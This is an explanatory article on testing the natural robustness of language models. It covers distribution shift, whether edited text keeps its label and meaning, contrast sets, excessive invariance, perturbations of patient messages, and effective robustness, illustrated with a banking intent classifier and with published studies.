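# Natural robustness of language models, and the assumptions that changed text keeps its label and its meaning

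## What it means for a language model to stay stable when text changes

A language model is a program that has learned to predict words from a large body of text, and people use it to sort, translate and write text and to answer questions. Robustness is how well the model keeps answering correctly when the text it receives differs from the text its builders used to train or test it. Natural robustness concerns differences that arise in ordinary use, when people aren't trying to fool the model. They mistype, word the same request in different ways, write in their own dialect and mention things that did not exist when the builders collected their data. To measure natural robustness, researchers mostly take pieces of text with known answers, change them, and count how often the model still gives the known answer. This count measures robustness only if the known answer is still correct for the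 changed text.

*Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a banking assistant in Malaysia whose intent classifier routes each customer message to the right part of the system. The developers trained the classifier on roughly 100,000 anonymised examples full of typos, informal phrasing and mixed languages, because customers write that way. Researchers outside a bank seldom get such messages. The industrial partner in *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026) could not share real customer conversations for legal and privacy reasons, so the experiments used public datasets, including BANKING77 (13,083 customer queries sorted into 77 kinds of request), both in their original form and with artificial noise added.

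Suppose a customer writes the message in the first row below, and the bank files it under "declined card payment", one of the BANKING77 categories. The other rows are invented variants like those a robustness test might contain.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Original | The shop declined my card this morning. |
| Typing errors | The shop declned my card this mornign. |
| Rewording | My card wouldn't go through at the shop this morning. |
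| Another dialect (colloquial Malaysian English) | My card kena declined at the shop this morning lah. |
| Another year | The till wouldn't take my watch this morning. |
| Irrelevant sentence added | The shop declined my card this morning. I was buying a cake for my sister. |

A bank clerk would probably send nearly all of these to the same queue. The clerk would need a moment to think about the watch, and the reworded message is close to a neighbouring category, "card not working". The two categories are easy to confuse. In *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024), a system that keeps several candidate categories when its prediction is uncertain kept exactly these two for the query "Is my card denied anywhere?"

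### Notation

Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey of natural language processing (NLP), put the many definitions in circulation into one frame. Call the input x and its gold label y, the answer that a test counts as correct. The model f turns an input into a prediction f(x). Its training pairs (x, y) come from a distribution D, which one can picture as a source that produces some messages often and others rarely. The test pairs (x′, y′) come from a different distribution D′. Robust accuracy is then

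robust accuracy = E [ f(x′) = y′ ], with (x′, y′) drawn from D′.

The bracket equals 1 when the prediction matches the gold label and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over D′. If a classifier sorts 870 out of 1,000 of next year's messages correctly, its estimated robust accuracy on next year's messages is 0.87. Its robust accuracy on dialect messages may be different. A model has a separate robust accuracy for each D′, so a claim that a model "is robust" is incomplete without a specified D′.

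The formula also uses y′, the right answer for the new text, rather than y. To get y′, researchers can pay people to label the new text, or they can copy the old label, which is free but may be wrong.

### Where the changed text comes from

A natural distribution shift is a difference between the text a model was built or tested on and the text it later receives, where nobody created the difference to fool the model. Examples are the bank's inbox two years later and the inbox of a branch in another country. A perturbation is a change that a tester makes to an existing item to see whether the model's answer changes, for instance by running a program that swaps neighbouring letters. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made the same distinction for images in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They called a shift natural if the test uses only unmodified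 images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness.

A deliberate attack goes further than a perturbation because the attacker tries many alterations, checks the model's output and keeps the ones that cause a mistake. The letter-swapping program makes its typos without regard to the classifier's output. Wang and colleagues group perturbations mainly under attacks, and the techniques do overlap, but the results mean different things. A failure rate under random typos estimates how well a model handles typos of that sort, while a successful attack proves that a bad input exists but doesn't show how often customers would write it.

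Some test sets fall between the natural and the artificial. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (2021) studies seven kinds of noise common in dialogue service traffic. Trained staff wrote the paraphrases, synonyms and abbreviations by hand. A program produced the misspellings and capitalization changes, partly because people don't naturally misspell words on purpose.

The distinction between artificial and natural changes matters partly because success on artificial changes may not carry over to natural ones. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models under 213 conditions and found little or no transfer in many cases. Wang and colleagues considered the same question relatively unexplored for text. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), a study of prompts rewritten to resemble learners' English, includes a warning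 that its generated variants do not cover the range of real learner English or everyday typing.

### New inputs, or new answers

Two things can differ between D and D′, and a short piece of probability separates them. The chance of meeting a message x with label y is the chance of meeting the message at all, times the chance that y is its correct label:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x).

When more customers start paying with watches, p(x) changes because messages about watches become more common, but the correct answer for each message stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If the bank then opens a separate queue for payments by watch and phone, p(y | x) changes, because the same message, "The till wouldn't take my watch this morning", now has a different correct answer. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives a clearer example, the phrase "it doesn't run",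 which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara.

Papers use "label shift" for two different changes. That review uses it for a change in p(y | x). Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, calls that change "concept shift" and uses "label shift" for a change in how common each label is, as when a network outage fills the inbox with messages about declined payments. *Drift Happens* (2026), which covers change over time, uses the terms as Michel does.

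Stability is desirable only under the first kind of change. Michel points out that swapping the labels in a two-label task would count as a distribution shift under the broadest definition, yet no model could do well on both versions. A classifier that keeps filing watch payments under cards after the bank has moved them is stable but wrong. One remedy is to add the missing context to the input, for example by stating that the review is about mascara or including the bank's current list of queues. The change in the rule then becomes a change in the input, which a model can handle, at least in principle.

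A further difficulty with large language models is that outsiders often do not know D. A public set of bank queries, for example, may have been in the training data. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2023), in *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP*, the journal version of the 2022 review, sorted more than 700 experiments by the kind of shift involved. The 2022 version already had a category, "assumed shift", for studies whose authors assumed without checking that test and training data differed, sometimes because the training data was not public.

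### Paired and unpaired tests

An unpaired test compares scores on two separate collections, such as messages from 2024 and messages from 2026. This is the obvious way to study natural shift, since nobody in 2026 rewrites a particular message from 2024. But the collections can differ in ways unrelated to the model. The later messages may be vaguer or less carefully labelled. Taori and colleagues addressed this by choosing image sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed. They also cited an experiment in which people did about equally well on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and on a later replication of it. This evidence makes it hard to attribute a gap between a model's two scores to the pictures.

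A paired test compares the answers to an item and to a changed version of the same item, so any vague messages are vague on both sides of the comparison. Pairing also reveals changes that cancel out in the totals. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 messages and a reworded version of each. It gets both versions right in 900 cases, only the original right in 40, only the rewording right in 30, and neither right in 30. Accuracy falls only from 94% to 93%, but 70 items are flips, right in one version and wrong in the other. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses this design, applying "semantics-preserving" changes to the prompts of existing public benchmarks.

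A paired test can work without gold labels. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) explains this through metamorphic testing, which software engineers proposed in 1998. A tester may not know the square of a number, but knows that the number and its negative must have the same square. In general, if a relation R_i holds between two inputs, a relation R_o must hold between their outputs, written R_i ⇒ R_o. For the bank, R_i could be "the second message is a paraphrase of the first" and R_o "both go to the same queue". A tester can use this one rule to check any number of message pairs, but it won't reveal an error if the classifier sends both messages to the same wrong queue.

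Without a gold label, the tester has to rely on R_i, which can be false. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such relations from the literature and ran 36 of them in about 560,000 tests on three models. Terragni writes that when the group examined 937 reported violations by hand, only around 62% were real faults. The causes of false alarms included paraphrases that changed the meaning and pairs of outputs that differed but were both acceptable.

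### Two assumptions

A change is label-preserving if the correct answer after it, y′, is the same as the correct answer before it, y. A change is meaning-preserving ("semantic-preserving" in the papers) if the changed text x′ still says what the original text x said. Wang and colleagues insist on distinguishing the two. For example, the sentence about the cake adds to what the message says, but the message still belongs in the same queue. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* that keeping the meaning only "mostly" guarantees the same label.

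Most paired tests with gold labels rest on the label assumption, because it lets the tester reuse the original labels. Robust accuracy is then E[f(x′) = y]. An item is valid if its recorded label is still correct. If "shop" is changed to "ATM" in the original message, the right category becomes "declined cash withdrawal". A tester who keeps the old label will then mark a classifier wrong for giving the new category and right for giving the old one. Some researchers make such label-changing edits on purpose and record the new label, to catch models that fail to change their answer. Wang and colleagues regard the two kinds of test as complementary, which is reasonable because a classifier that gave every message the same label would pass any test of stability.

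### Why the label assumption looked safe for images

The practice of keeping the old label after changing an input came into NLP largely from computer vision. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that changes too small to see could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. They reasonably assumed that such changes "do not normally change the underlying class" of a picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified this assumption by how computers store pictures. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range from darkest to brightest. If every pixel changes by less than that, the change is below the precision of the data and a classifier should not respond to it, so the picture keeps its label (y′ = y) and nobody needs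 to check it again.

Letters and words are discrete, so text can't be changed by tiny fractions the way an image can. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) write in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that in text "all changes are perceptible", and that replacing a single word can drastically alter what a document means. Readers do overlook some changes, such as letters in the wrong order, but the number of altered letters is a poor guide to which ones. Changing one letter turns "My card is now working" into "My card is not working", which reverses the meaning, while dropping one letter from "declined" leaves "declned", which most readers would still understand. Researchers on text therefore replaced the limit on the size of a change with a requirement that the meaning stay the same. This is much harder to check because, as Michel notes, there is no agreed way to measure how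 close two sentences are in meaning.

Even for images, the assumption that a changed input keeps its label holds only when the changes are small enough. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) wrote this assumption as O(x′) = O(x) for every permitted change, where O is a labelling "oracle", in practice a group of people. They then showed that it can fail by altering 20 pixels to turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. They also tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep its correct original answer under any change within a set limit. On images they altered by hand within that limit, the classifier agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time, because it kept its original answers when the changes had led people to give different ones.

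The same paper proves that building a perfect distance measure is as hard as solving the task itself. Such a measure would always place inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, so anyone who had it could classify every new input correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. For text, this means a similarity score may still be useful for discarding bad paraphrases, but it shouldn't be expected to guarantee that a paraphrase keeps its label.

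### When the answer is free text

With 77 fixed categories, checking whether f(x′) = y′ means comparing two names. Many language models now write a reply instead of choosing a category. Asked about the declined card, an assistant might advise the customer to check the balance or the card's expiry date, and both replies could be good. Wang and colleagues call robustness "less well defined" for generated text, because it needs a reliable way to relate one open-ended text to another. *LANTERN* (2026) has separate standards for the two settings. With fixed choices, the model should keep picking the correct one, on the stated assumption that the question's meaning has not changed. In open-ended writing, it should preserve the key information and keep to the task.

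Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, define a robust model as one that stays accurate, consistent and reliable however users phrase their questions. Their formula adds the error on the original text, the error on the changed text and the distance between the two results, using the most damaging change from a permitted set. Using the worst case suits attacks better than ordinary use, where the average over what customers really send usually matters more. The formula also doesn't specify how to measure the error in a paragraph of advice or the distance between two such paragraphs. Testers commonly use a similarity score or an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether two texts mean the same or whether an answer is correct. Terragni's group used a similarity score, which, he concedes, "effectively becomes part of the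 oracle", so its mistakes count as the tested model's. Language models can also word their replies differently when the same message arrives twice, and a tester who finds two different replies to the declined card has to rule that out before blaming the typo.

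## Deciding whether the right answer should stay the same

Before a tester can score a changed item, someone has to decide its correct answer. The old answer may still be correct, a different one may have replaced it, or several answers may be acceptable within limits. The decision depends on both the edit and the task, because some tasks concern a text's content, others its style, and others a single detail. The meaning and the label can each stay the same or change, which gives four combinations.

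| Meaning | Label | Task | Edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Send a bank message to the right queue | "declned" becomes "declined" | "Declined card payment" before and after |
| Kept | Changed | Decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English | "why" becomes "wherefore" | Modern before, Early Modern after |
| Changed | Kept | Name the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII | The paragraph gains a sentence about another player in another game | John Elway before and after |
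| Changed | Changed | Decide whether a film review is positive or negative | "worst" becomes "wildest", and 3 stars out of 10 become 8 | Negative before, positive after |

Correcting a typo is the easiest case, because it restores the word the customer meant. Even then, the right answer stays the same only for tasks like the bank's. A program that marks school spelling tests, for example, should give a different mark when somebody corrects the spelling.

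In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) generally accept that the correct output stays the same as long as the meaning does, but they give an exception. If the task is to date the English in a passage, replacing "why" with its old synonym "wherefore" can change the right answer while keeping the meaning. The same swap in a film review would leave the label unchanged. Identifying a writer's dialect, judging how formal a letter is and finding grammatical mistakes also depend on the form of the text, so even a perfect paraphrase can change the answer.

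### Added sentences that should make no difference

The quarterback question comes from Jia and Liang (2017), *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is taken word for word from the paragraph. They added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." to the end of a paragraph about the Super Bowl. This adds a claim to the paragraph but doesn't change the answer to the question. A model that had correctly answered John Elway switched to Jeff Dean.

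Jia and Liang decided against paraphrasing because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Instead they added a sentence that changed the paragraph's meaning but not the right answer. For example, a program took the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", and added the made-up answer "Central Park" to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." This statement concerns a different network and market, so it doesn't contradict the true answer. Five crowd workers then corrected the grammar of each sentence, and three others removed any that were still ungrammatical or contradicted the correct answer. Jia and Liang put the sentence at the end of the paragraph because one in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

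The main version of the test was an attack because the program tried the approved sentences on the model and kept the most damaging one. A milder version added one approved sentence at random. The researchers scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 under the attack and to about 47 with the random sentence. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 with the random sentence, which supports the decision to keep the old answers.

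Jia and Liang call the weakness they found overstability. The models treated a sentence that shared words with the question as if it answered the question, and missed that it was about someone else. So even a test whose correct answer never changes can reveal that a model responds too little to differences in meaning.

### Edits that change the answer

However, most tests that keep the old answer do not detect when a classifier ignores an edit that should change its answer. A classifier that ignores every edit has f(x′) = f(x) for every pair, so its robust accuracy equals its accuracy on the originals, say 94%. If the edits reverse the verdicts of film reviews and there are only two labels, the classifier is right about an edited review only when it is wrong about the original. Its accuracy on the edited reviews is therefore 6%, and it never gets both members of a pair right. For edits of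 this kind, Wang and colleagues define robust behaviour as f(x′) = y′ and f(x′) ≠ y.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the makers of every new dataset also write contrast sets for it. A contrast set is a small group of items that closely resemble one original test item but usually have a different correct answer. The makers list the skills the dataset should test, draw items from the test set, and edit each one slightly by hand to change the answer. One review said that a director's efforts "add up to so very little". An editor made the review positive by changing this to say that they "come to fruition" and adjusting the rest to match. Editors don't look at a model's answers while they work, because the set would then tend to target that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, so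 1,000 items would take about 17 to 50 hours.

A model passes a contrast set C(x) only if it answers everything in it correctly, including the original: f(x′) = y′ for all (x′, y′) in C(x). Gardner and colleagues call the share of sets that a model passes its contrast consistency. They wrote sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Four of the results, in per cent:

| Task | Original test | Edited items | Contrast consistency |
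|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Does an argument support or oppose a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The models date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores can't be used to judge current systems. Consistency will also be lower than accuracy because it requires several right answers at once. If errors on the original and edited film reviews were independent, consistency would be about 79% (0.938 × 0.842), which is close to the observed figure.

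That can't explain the last row, since chance alone would give about 30%. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". Gardner and colleagues conclude that the program almost never changed its choice in response to the words after "with". It would have scored as very stable on a test that only replaced those words with synonyms.

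The edited items might have been harder than the originals or badly written. To check this, researchers who had not written them answered at least 100 originals and their edited versions in each of four datasets. Their scores hardly changed on film reviews (94.3 and 93.9) but fell from 95.2 to 88.4 on questions about what a word refers to, so harder or badly written items may explain part of the models' drop there. Even a perfect score on contrast sets would not prove that a model gets every close variant of an item right, since nobody can write them all.

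In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers do the editing and used the results for training as well as testing. They asked each worker to reverse a film review's verdict while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers changed the star rating. Others used quotation marks to turn praise into sarcasm, or changed the description of a world from fantastic to "supposed to be fantastic". The researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the verdict was still the same. When two workers edited the same review, both changed only about a quarter of the places that either one changed. A review's verdict can evidently be reversed through many different small edits, and any one test includes only a few of them.

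A simple classifier based on word counts, trained on 1,700 original reviews, scored 80% on original reviews and 51% on edited ones, no better than guessing. It had learned to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with complaints. The editors had no reason to change those words when they reversed a review's verdict, so the words stayed in place. BERT, a 2018 language model already trained on much more text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

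Training on originals and edits together raised the simple classifier's accuracy to 87.3% on edited reviews and 83.7% on originals. It also helped with a natural shift from film reviews to Amazon product reviews, where BERT trained on the mixture scored 85.1%, against 80.0% for BERT trained on an equal number of original film reviews. However, the edits leave traces that a model could in principle exploit. Another BERT model could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

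### When stability guarantees an error

The classifier that ignores every edit is an extreme case of what Tramèr and colleagues call excessive invariance, where a model keeps its answer although the correct answer has changed. Their argument applies to any model. Let S(x) be the set of changed versions of x over which the tester wants the answer to stay constant, and let O(x) be the correct label of x. Suppose S(x) contains two inputs, a and b, with O(a) ≠ O(b). A model that is constant over S(x) gives a and b the same answer, so it must be wrong about at least one of them, however well it was trained.

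A tester who copies the old label onto everything in S(x) will not see the error. Suppose the permitted edits include replacing any one word in a bank message, and 10% of the resulting messages, such as one where "shop" becomes "ATM", belong in a different queue. A classifier that always gives the original queue is right about only 90% of the messages but scores 100% against the copied labels, while a classifier that is right about every message scores 90%.

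Permitting only smaller changes removes the contradiction, but the test can then miss some of the model's errors. Write ε\*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a different correct label. If the limit on changes is below ε\*(x), every permitted change keeps the label. But the test then excludes inputs that are further away and still have the same label, and the model may get them wrong. If the limit is above ε\*(x), some permitted changes give x a different correct label. Only a perfect measure of distance, which is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, would let a tester avoid both problems.

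To see how often classifiers make this error, Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits and asked 40 people to read them. In one set of 100 images, with about 25 pixels altered on average, at least 70% of readers agreed on a new digit for 55. On the images whose label had changed, an ordinary classifier gave the same answer as people 80% of the time, while five classifiers designed to resist small changes did so only 27% to 58% of the time. Such a classifier can still do well on ordinary test images, because the collection has few or no examples near the border between digits. A similar gap in the data helped the film classifiers that relied on "horror".

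The argument about a and b doesn't depend on any property of pictures, so it holds for text under any set of permitted edits. Choosing a limit is, if anything, harder for text, because changing one letter can reverse a message's meaning, and two messages with hardly a word in common can belong in the same queue. The percentages, however, come from small images of digits and from classifiers designed to ignore changes in pixels, so they can't be used to predict how often a language model will miss a change of meaning. A developer who trains a model to ignore typos or paraphrases would have to measure that rate separately, using edits that do change the answer.

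### When the wording is evidence

So far, each text has had one correct label, and the only question has been whether an edit changed it. Some edits keep the facts in a message the same but change what a reader might infer about its writer. An urgent message suggests a serious problem, and a hesitant one suggests that the writer is unsure of the facts. Dialect can indicate where the writer lives. Whether a model should respond to such signs depends partly on what its users want from it.

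Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, studied this with messages from patients. They used 61 computer-written summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions tied to one sex. They changed each text in nine ways that, in the researchers' view, left the clinical facts alone. A language model swapped or removed the patient's gender and made the tone "uncertain" or "colorful". Simple programs added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put the text in all capitals or all lower case. One patient being treated for melanoma asks whether a rash on the arms and legs is a side effect. The uncertain version begins "I think I've developed a rash" and ends "I'm not sure", and the colorful one begins "Oh god".

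Four models, including GPT-4, replied to every version in their own words. One of them, Llama-3-8B, then extracted three yes-or-no decisions from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or have a test or other resource. To allow for chance variation between replies, the researchers repeated the unedited messages and subtracted the changes that occurred without any edit. The remaining effects of seven of the edits on advice to manage at home, in percentage points, were as follows.

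| Edit | Advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The right-hand column covers only cases with a clinician's answer on record, which make up 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit ones. The answer for the original message is counted as correct for every edited version. Decisions about visits and resources changed less, by about 3 points on average.

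In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the models to name the disease in 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on average across seven edits. Keeping the original answer is easier to defend here, since the correct diagnosis doesn't depend on capitals or spacing. A repeat of the main experiment with the models' randomness switched off is harder to interpret. The paper reports that 24% of recommendations changed, but its table lists the same 24% for the unedited baseline, and the figures for typos and capitals are less than one point higher.

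The argument for keeping the answer the same is that the patient has the same rash and takes the same drugs in every version, and neither tone nor spelling makes the rash less serious. Fairness is another reason, because writing style varies between groups of people. Gourabathina and colleagues chose their edits to imitate patients with health anxiety, limited English or little experience with technology, and a model that recommends less care for these patients because of how they write treats them unfairly. They also cite earlier work in which language models linked African American English with racial stereotypes.

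Models may be bad at drawing inferences from style. When the researchers removed gender markers and asked the models to guess the patient's gender, the best model was right 55% of the time. Assertive wording can also mislead models. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when the prompt included someone else's opinion, worded assertively.

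An adapted answer can be right because some of these edits change the evidence. A patient who writes "I think I've developed a rash" is less sure of having one, and a doctor might reasonably ask for a photograph before giving advice. "Oh god" may be a habit of speech or a sign of severe discomfort, and a doctor reading a message can't always tell which. A tester who calls such edits meaning-preserving should therefore defend that judgement. It is much easier to defend for extra spaces and lower case, where the study still found changes of around 6 points. Dialect can also change the right answer. Someone who asks in British English how long to fry chips wants a different answer from an American who uses the same word for crisps.

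One way to settle such cases is to see whether medically trained readers change their own answers. In a follow-up study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students made the same three decisions on 800 texts. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The researchers concluded that the students' answers changed less than the models' did when gender or tone was altered. This supports keeping the old answer, although the students often disagreed with one another.

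However, the comparison with the models is weaker than it looks, because it relies on mutual information, which measures how well the decision on one version predicts the decision on the other. A model that gives every patient the same advice scores zero on this measure, even though its advice never changes. The models in this study almost never advised patients to manage at home and nearly always recommended tests or other resources.

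When GPT-4 turned the cases into dialogues and then summaries, the pattern reversed, and the students changed their decisions more than the models did. With summaries, they advised managing at home over 30% more often. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that the rewriting hid or dropped clinical information. If so, the students may have been right to change their answers, and the models' stability would be excessive invariance.

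A tester can set different rules for different parts of a reply. The patient-message study, for example, let the wording vary and compared only the three decisions. A bank could require an urgent message to go to the same queue as a calm one but let it move up that queue. A tester can also allow a change in one direction but not in the other. In the rash example, a tester might accept a more reassuring tone after "Oh god", and even a recommendation to come in sooner, but count it as an error if the model now tells the patient to stay at home.

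## Testing on text from new sources, periods and users

An unpaired test, such as the comparison of the bank's messages from 2024 and 2026, uses text that people wrote for their own purposes. Someone labels each message as written, so there is no risk that a later edit makes the label wrong. But the comparison is fair only if the bank's clerks sort the new messages by the same standard as the old ones and the new messages are no harder for people to sort.

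### Building the test

The tester chooses what will differ between the two collections, such as the source, the period or the users, and tries to keep everything else the same. The tester then collects the text, labels it afresh and compares scores, preferably alongside people's scores on the same items. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, did this for SQuAD, whose questions are all about Wikipedia paragraphs. They took passages from New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

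They also built a new Wikipedia test set as a control. It used 48 articles that were not in SQuAD's training or development sets, in the versions online around SQuAD's release in June 2016. A large drop in scores on this set would have suggested a fault in their procedure, or that developers had tuned their models to the old test.

The researchers joined some of the newspaper's short paragraphs to match the lengths of SQuAD's passages. Crowd workers then wrote questions under nearly the same conditions as SQuAD's original workers, with the same instructions and the same pay, adjusted for inflation. For each passage, one worker wrote and answered up to five questions, and at least two others answered each question independently. Members of the research team practised on 500 old questions, checked their answers, and then answered about 1,000 questions from each set.

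More than 100 models submitted to SQuAD's public ranking were tested on the new test sets. The table shows the drops in F1 from the original SQuAD, where the human team scored 95.1.

| New text | Average model | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

People scored 2.7 points lower on the new Wikipedia questions than on the old ones, although the source was the same, so the new questions or answers were probably a little harder or less clean. People scored only another 0.3 points lower on the Amazon set, while BERT scored another 10 points lower. This is good evidence that the reviews were a problem for BERT but not for people, or at least not for researchers who had practised.

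Miller and colleagues also separated the possible causes of a drop. Let S be the old test sample, drawn from a distribution D, and S′ the new sample, drawn from D′. If L is the model's error, then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

L_S − L_D is the effect of developers tuning their models to the old test, L_D − L_D′ is the effect of changing the kind of text, and L_D′ − L_S′ is chance variation in drawing the new sample. On the new Wikipedia set, the margin of error from sampling was about 0.6 points. The models scored similarly on the two Wikipedia sets, which suggests that tuning to the old test had little effect, even after years of competition. Nearly all of the Amazon drop therefore comes from the change in the kind of text.

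### The labelling standard and the difficulty for people

That term still combines the model's weaknesses with any change in the labels or in how hard the text is for everyone. Suppose the bank's classifier agrees with the recorded labels on 94% of the 2024 messages and 88% of the 2026 messages. An experienced clerk who sorts both collections without seeing the labels agrees with them on 97% and 92%. The classifier's agreement fell by 6 points and the clerk's by 5, so most of the classifier's drop may come from vaguer messages or less careful labelling. If the clerk had scored 97% both times, the classifier would be the likelier cause. Subtracting the clerk's drop from the classifier's is only a rough guide, because the two may get different messages wrong.

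A label can also go out of date without anyone having made a mistake. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes medical questions whose accepted answers changed as new evidence appeared.

Miller and colleagues also looked for differences in difficulty. In samples of 192 questions per set, 8% of SQuAD's questions required general knowledge to connect their wording to the passage's, compared with 20% of Reddit's and 19% of Amazon's. To test whether this mattered, they calculated models' scores for each kind of question and predicted the overall score from the new mixture. The change in mixture accounted for almost none of the drop. Differences in answer type and sentence structure accounted for only a small part, and the researchers could not explain why Reddit and Amazon were so much harder for the models than the newspaper.

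*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic problems written to match the older GSM8k, and tested the match with human annotators in two ways. Annotators were shown four old problems and one new one, and offered a reward for finding the new one. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, where guessing would give 20%. Under time pressure, annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was not harder for them.

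Statistical tests can pick up differences that people miss. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) applied several to the 50 GSM1k problems then public, and one distinguished the new problems from the old slightly better than chance. Text from new sources doesn't need to pass such a test, since Amazon reviews are supposed to look different from Wikipedia. It is still necessary to compare how many of the old and new problems people can solve.

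### Effective robustness

Models that do well on the original test usually do well on shifted text too. A new model's higher score on Amazon questions may therefore show only that it is better at answering questions in general. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure that allows for this, called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the original test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same original accuracy. Researchers estimate β by plotting the two accuracies for many ordinary models and fitting a line. They usually first convert each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and brings the points closer to a straight line.

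Suppose the bank's ordinary classifiers follow a line on which 80% on old messages goes with 70% on new ones, and 90% goes with 82%. Two further classifiers have the scores that Taori and colleagues used to illustrate the problem:

| Classifier | Old messages | New messages | Expected on new messages | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 82% | −6 points |

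The bank should still use B if it cares most about the new messages, because B sorts more of them correctly. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher, who may want to find out what makes A robust and add it to a more accurate classifier.

A technique can raise a model's effective robustness and still make it less accurate on shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a technique is applied to a given model. On one test using neighbouring video frames, image models trained to resist tiny adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, so on average they were less accurate on the shifted frames than similar models without this training.

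In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied effective robustness to text. They tested over 350 models on SQuAD and on 15 other collections of questions, including the four by Miller and colleagues. Almost every model scored lower on average on the other collections than on SQuAD, where people reach an F1 of about 95.

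Models fine-tuned (trained further) on SQuAD mostly lay along one line, and neither their size nor training meant to improve robustness moved them far from it. Models given only instructions, or instructions with a few worked examples in the prompt, lay above the line. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model given examples in its prompt by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well elsewhere. Among GPT-type models, fine-tuning on 1,024 examples instead of 16 lowered effective robustness.

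However, many of the 15 collections differ from SQuAD in how their makers gathered the questions as well as in the source of the text. Miller and colleagues had avoided such comparisons, pointing out that human scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, one of the 15. Part of the average drop may therefore have nothing to do with the models.

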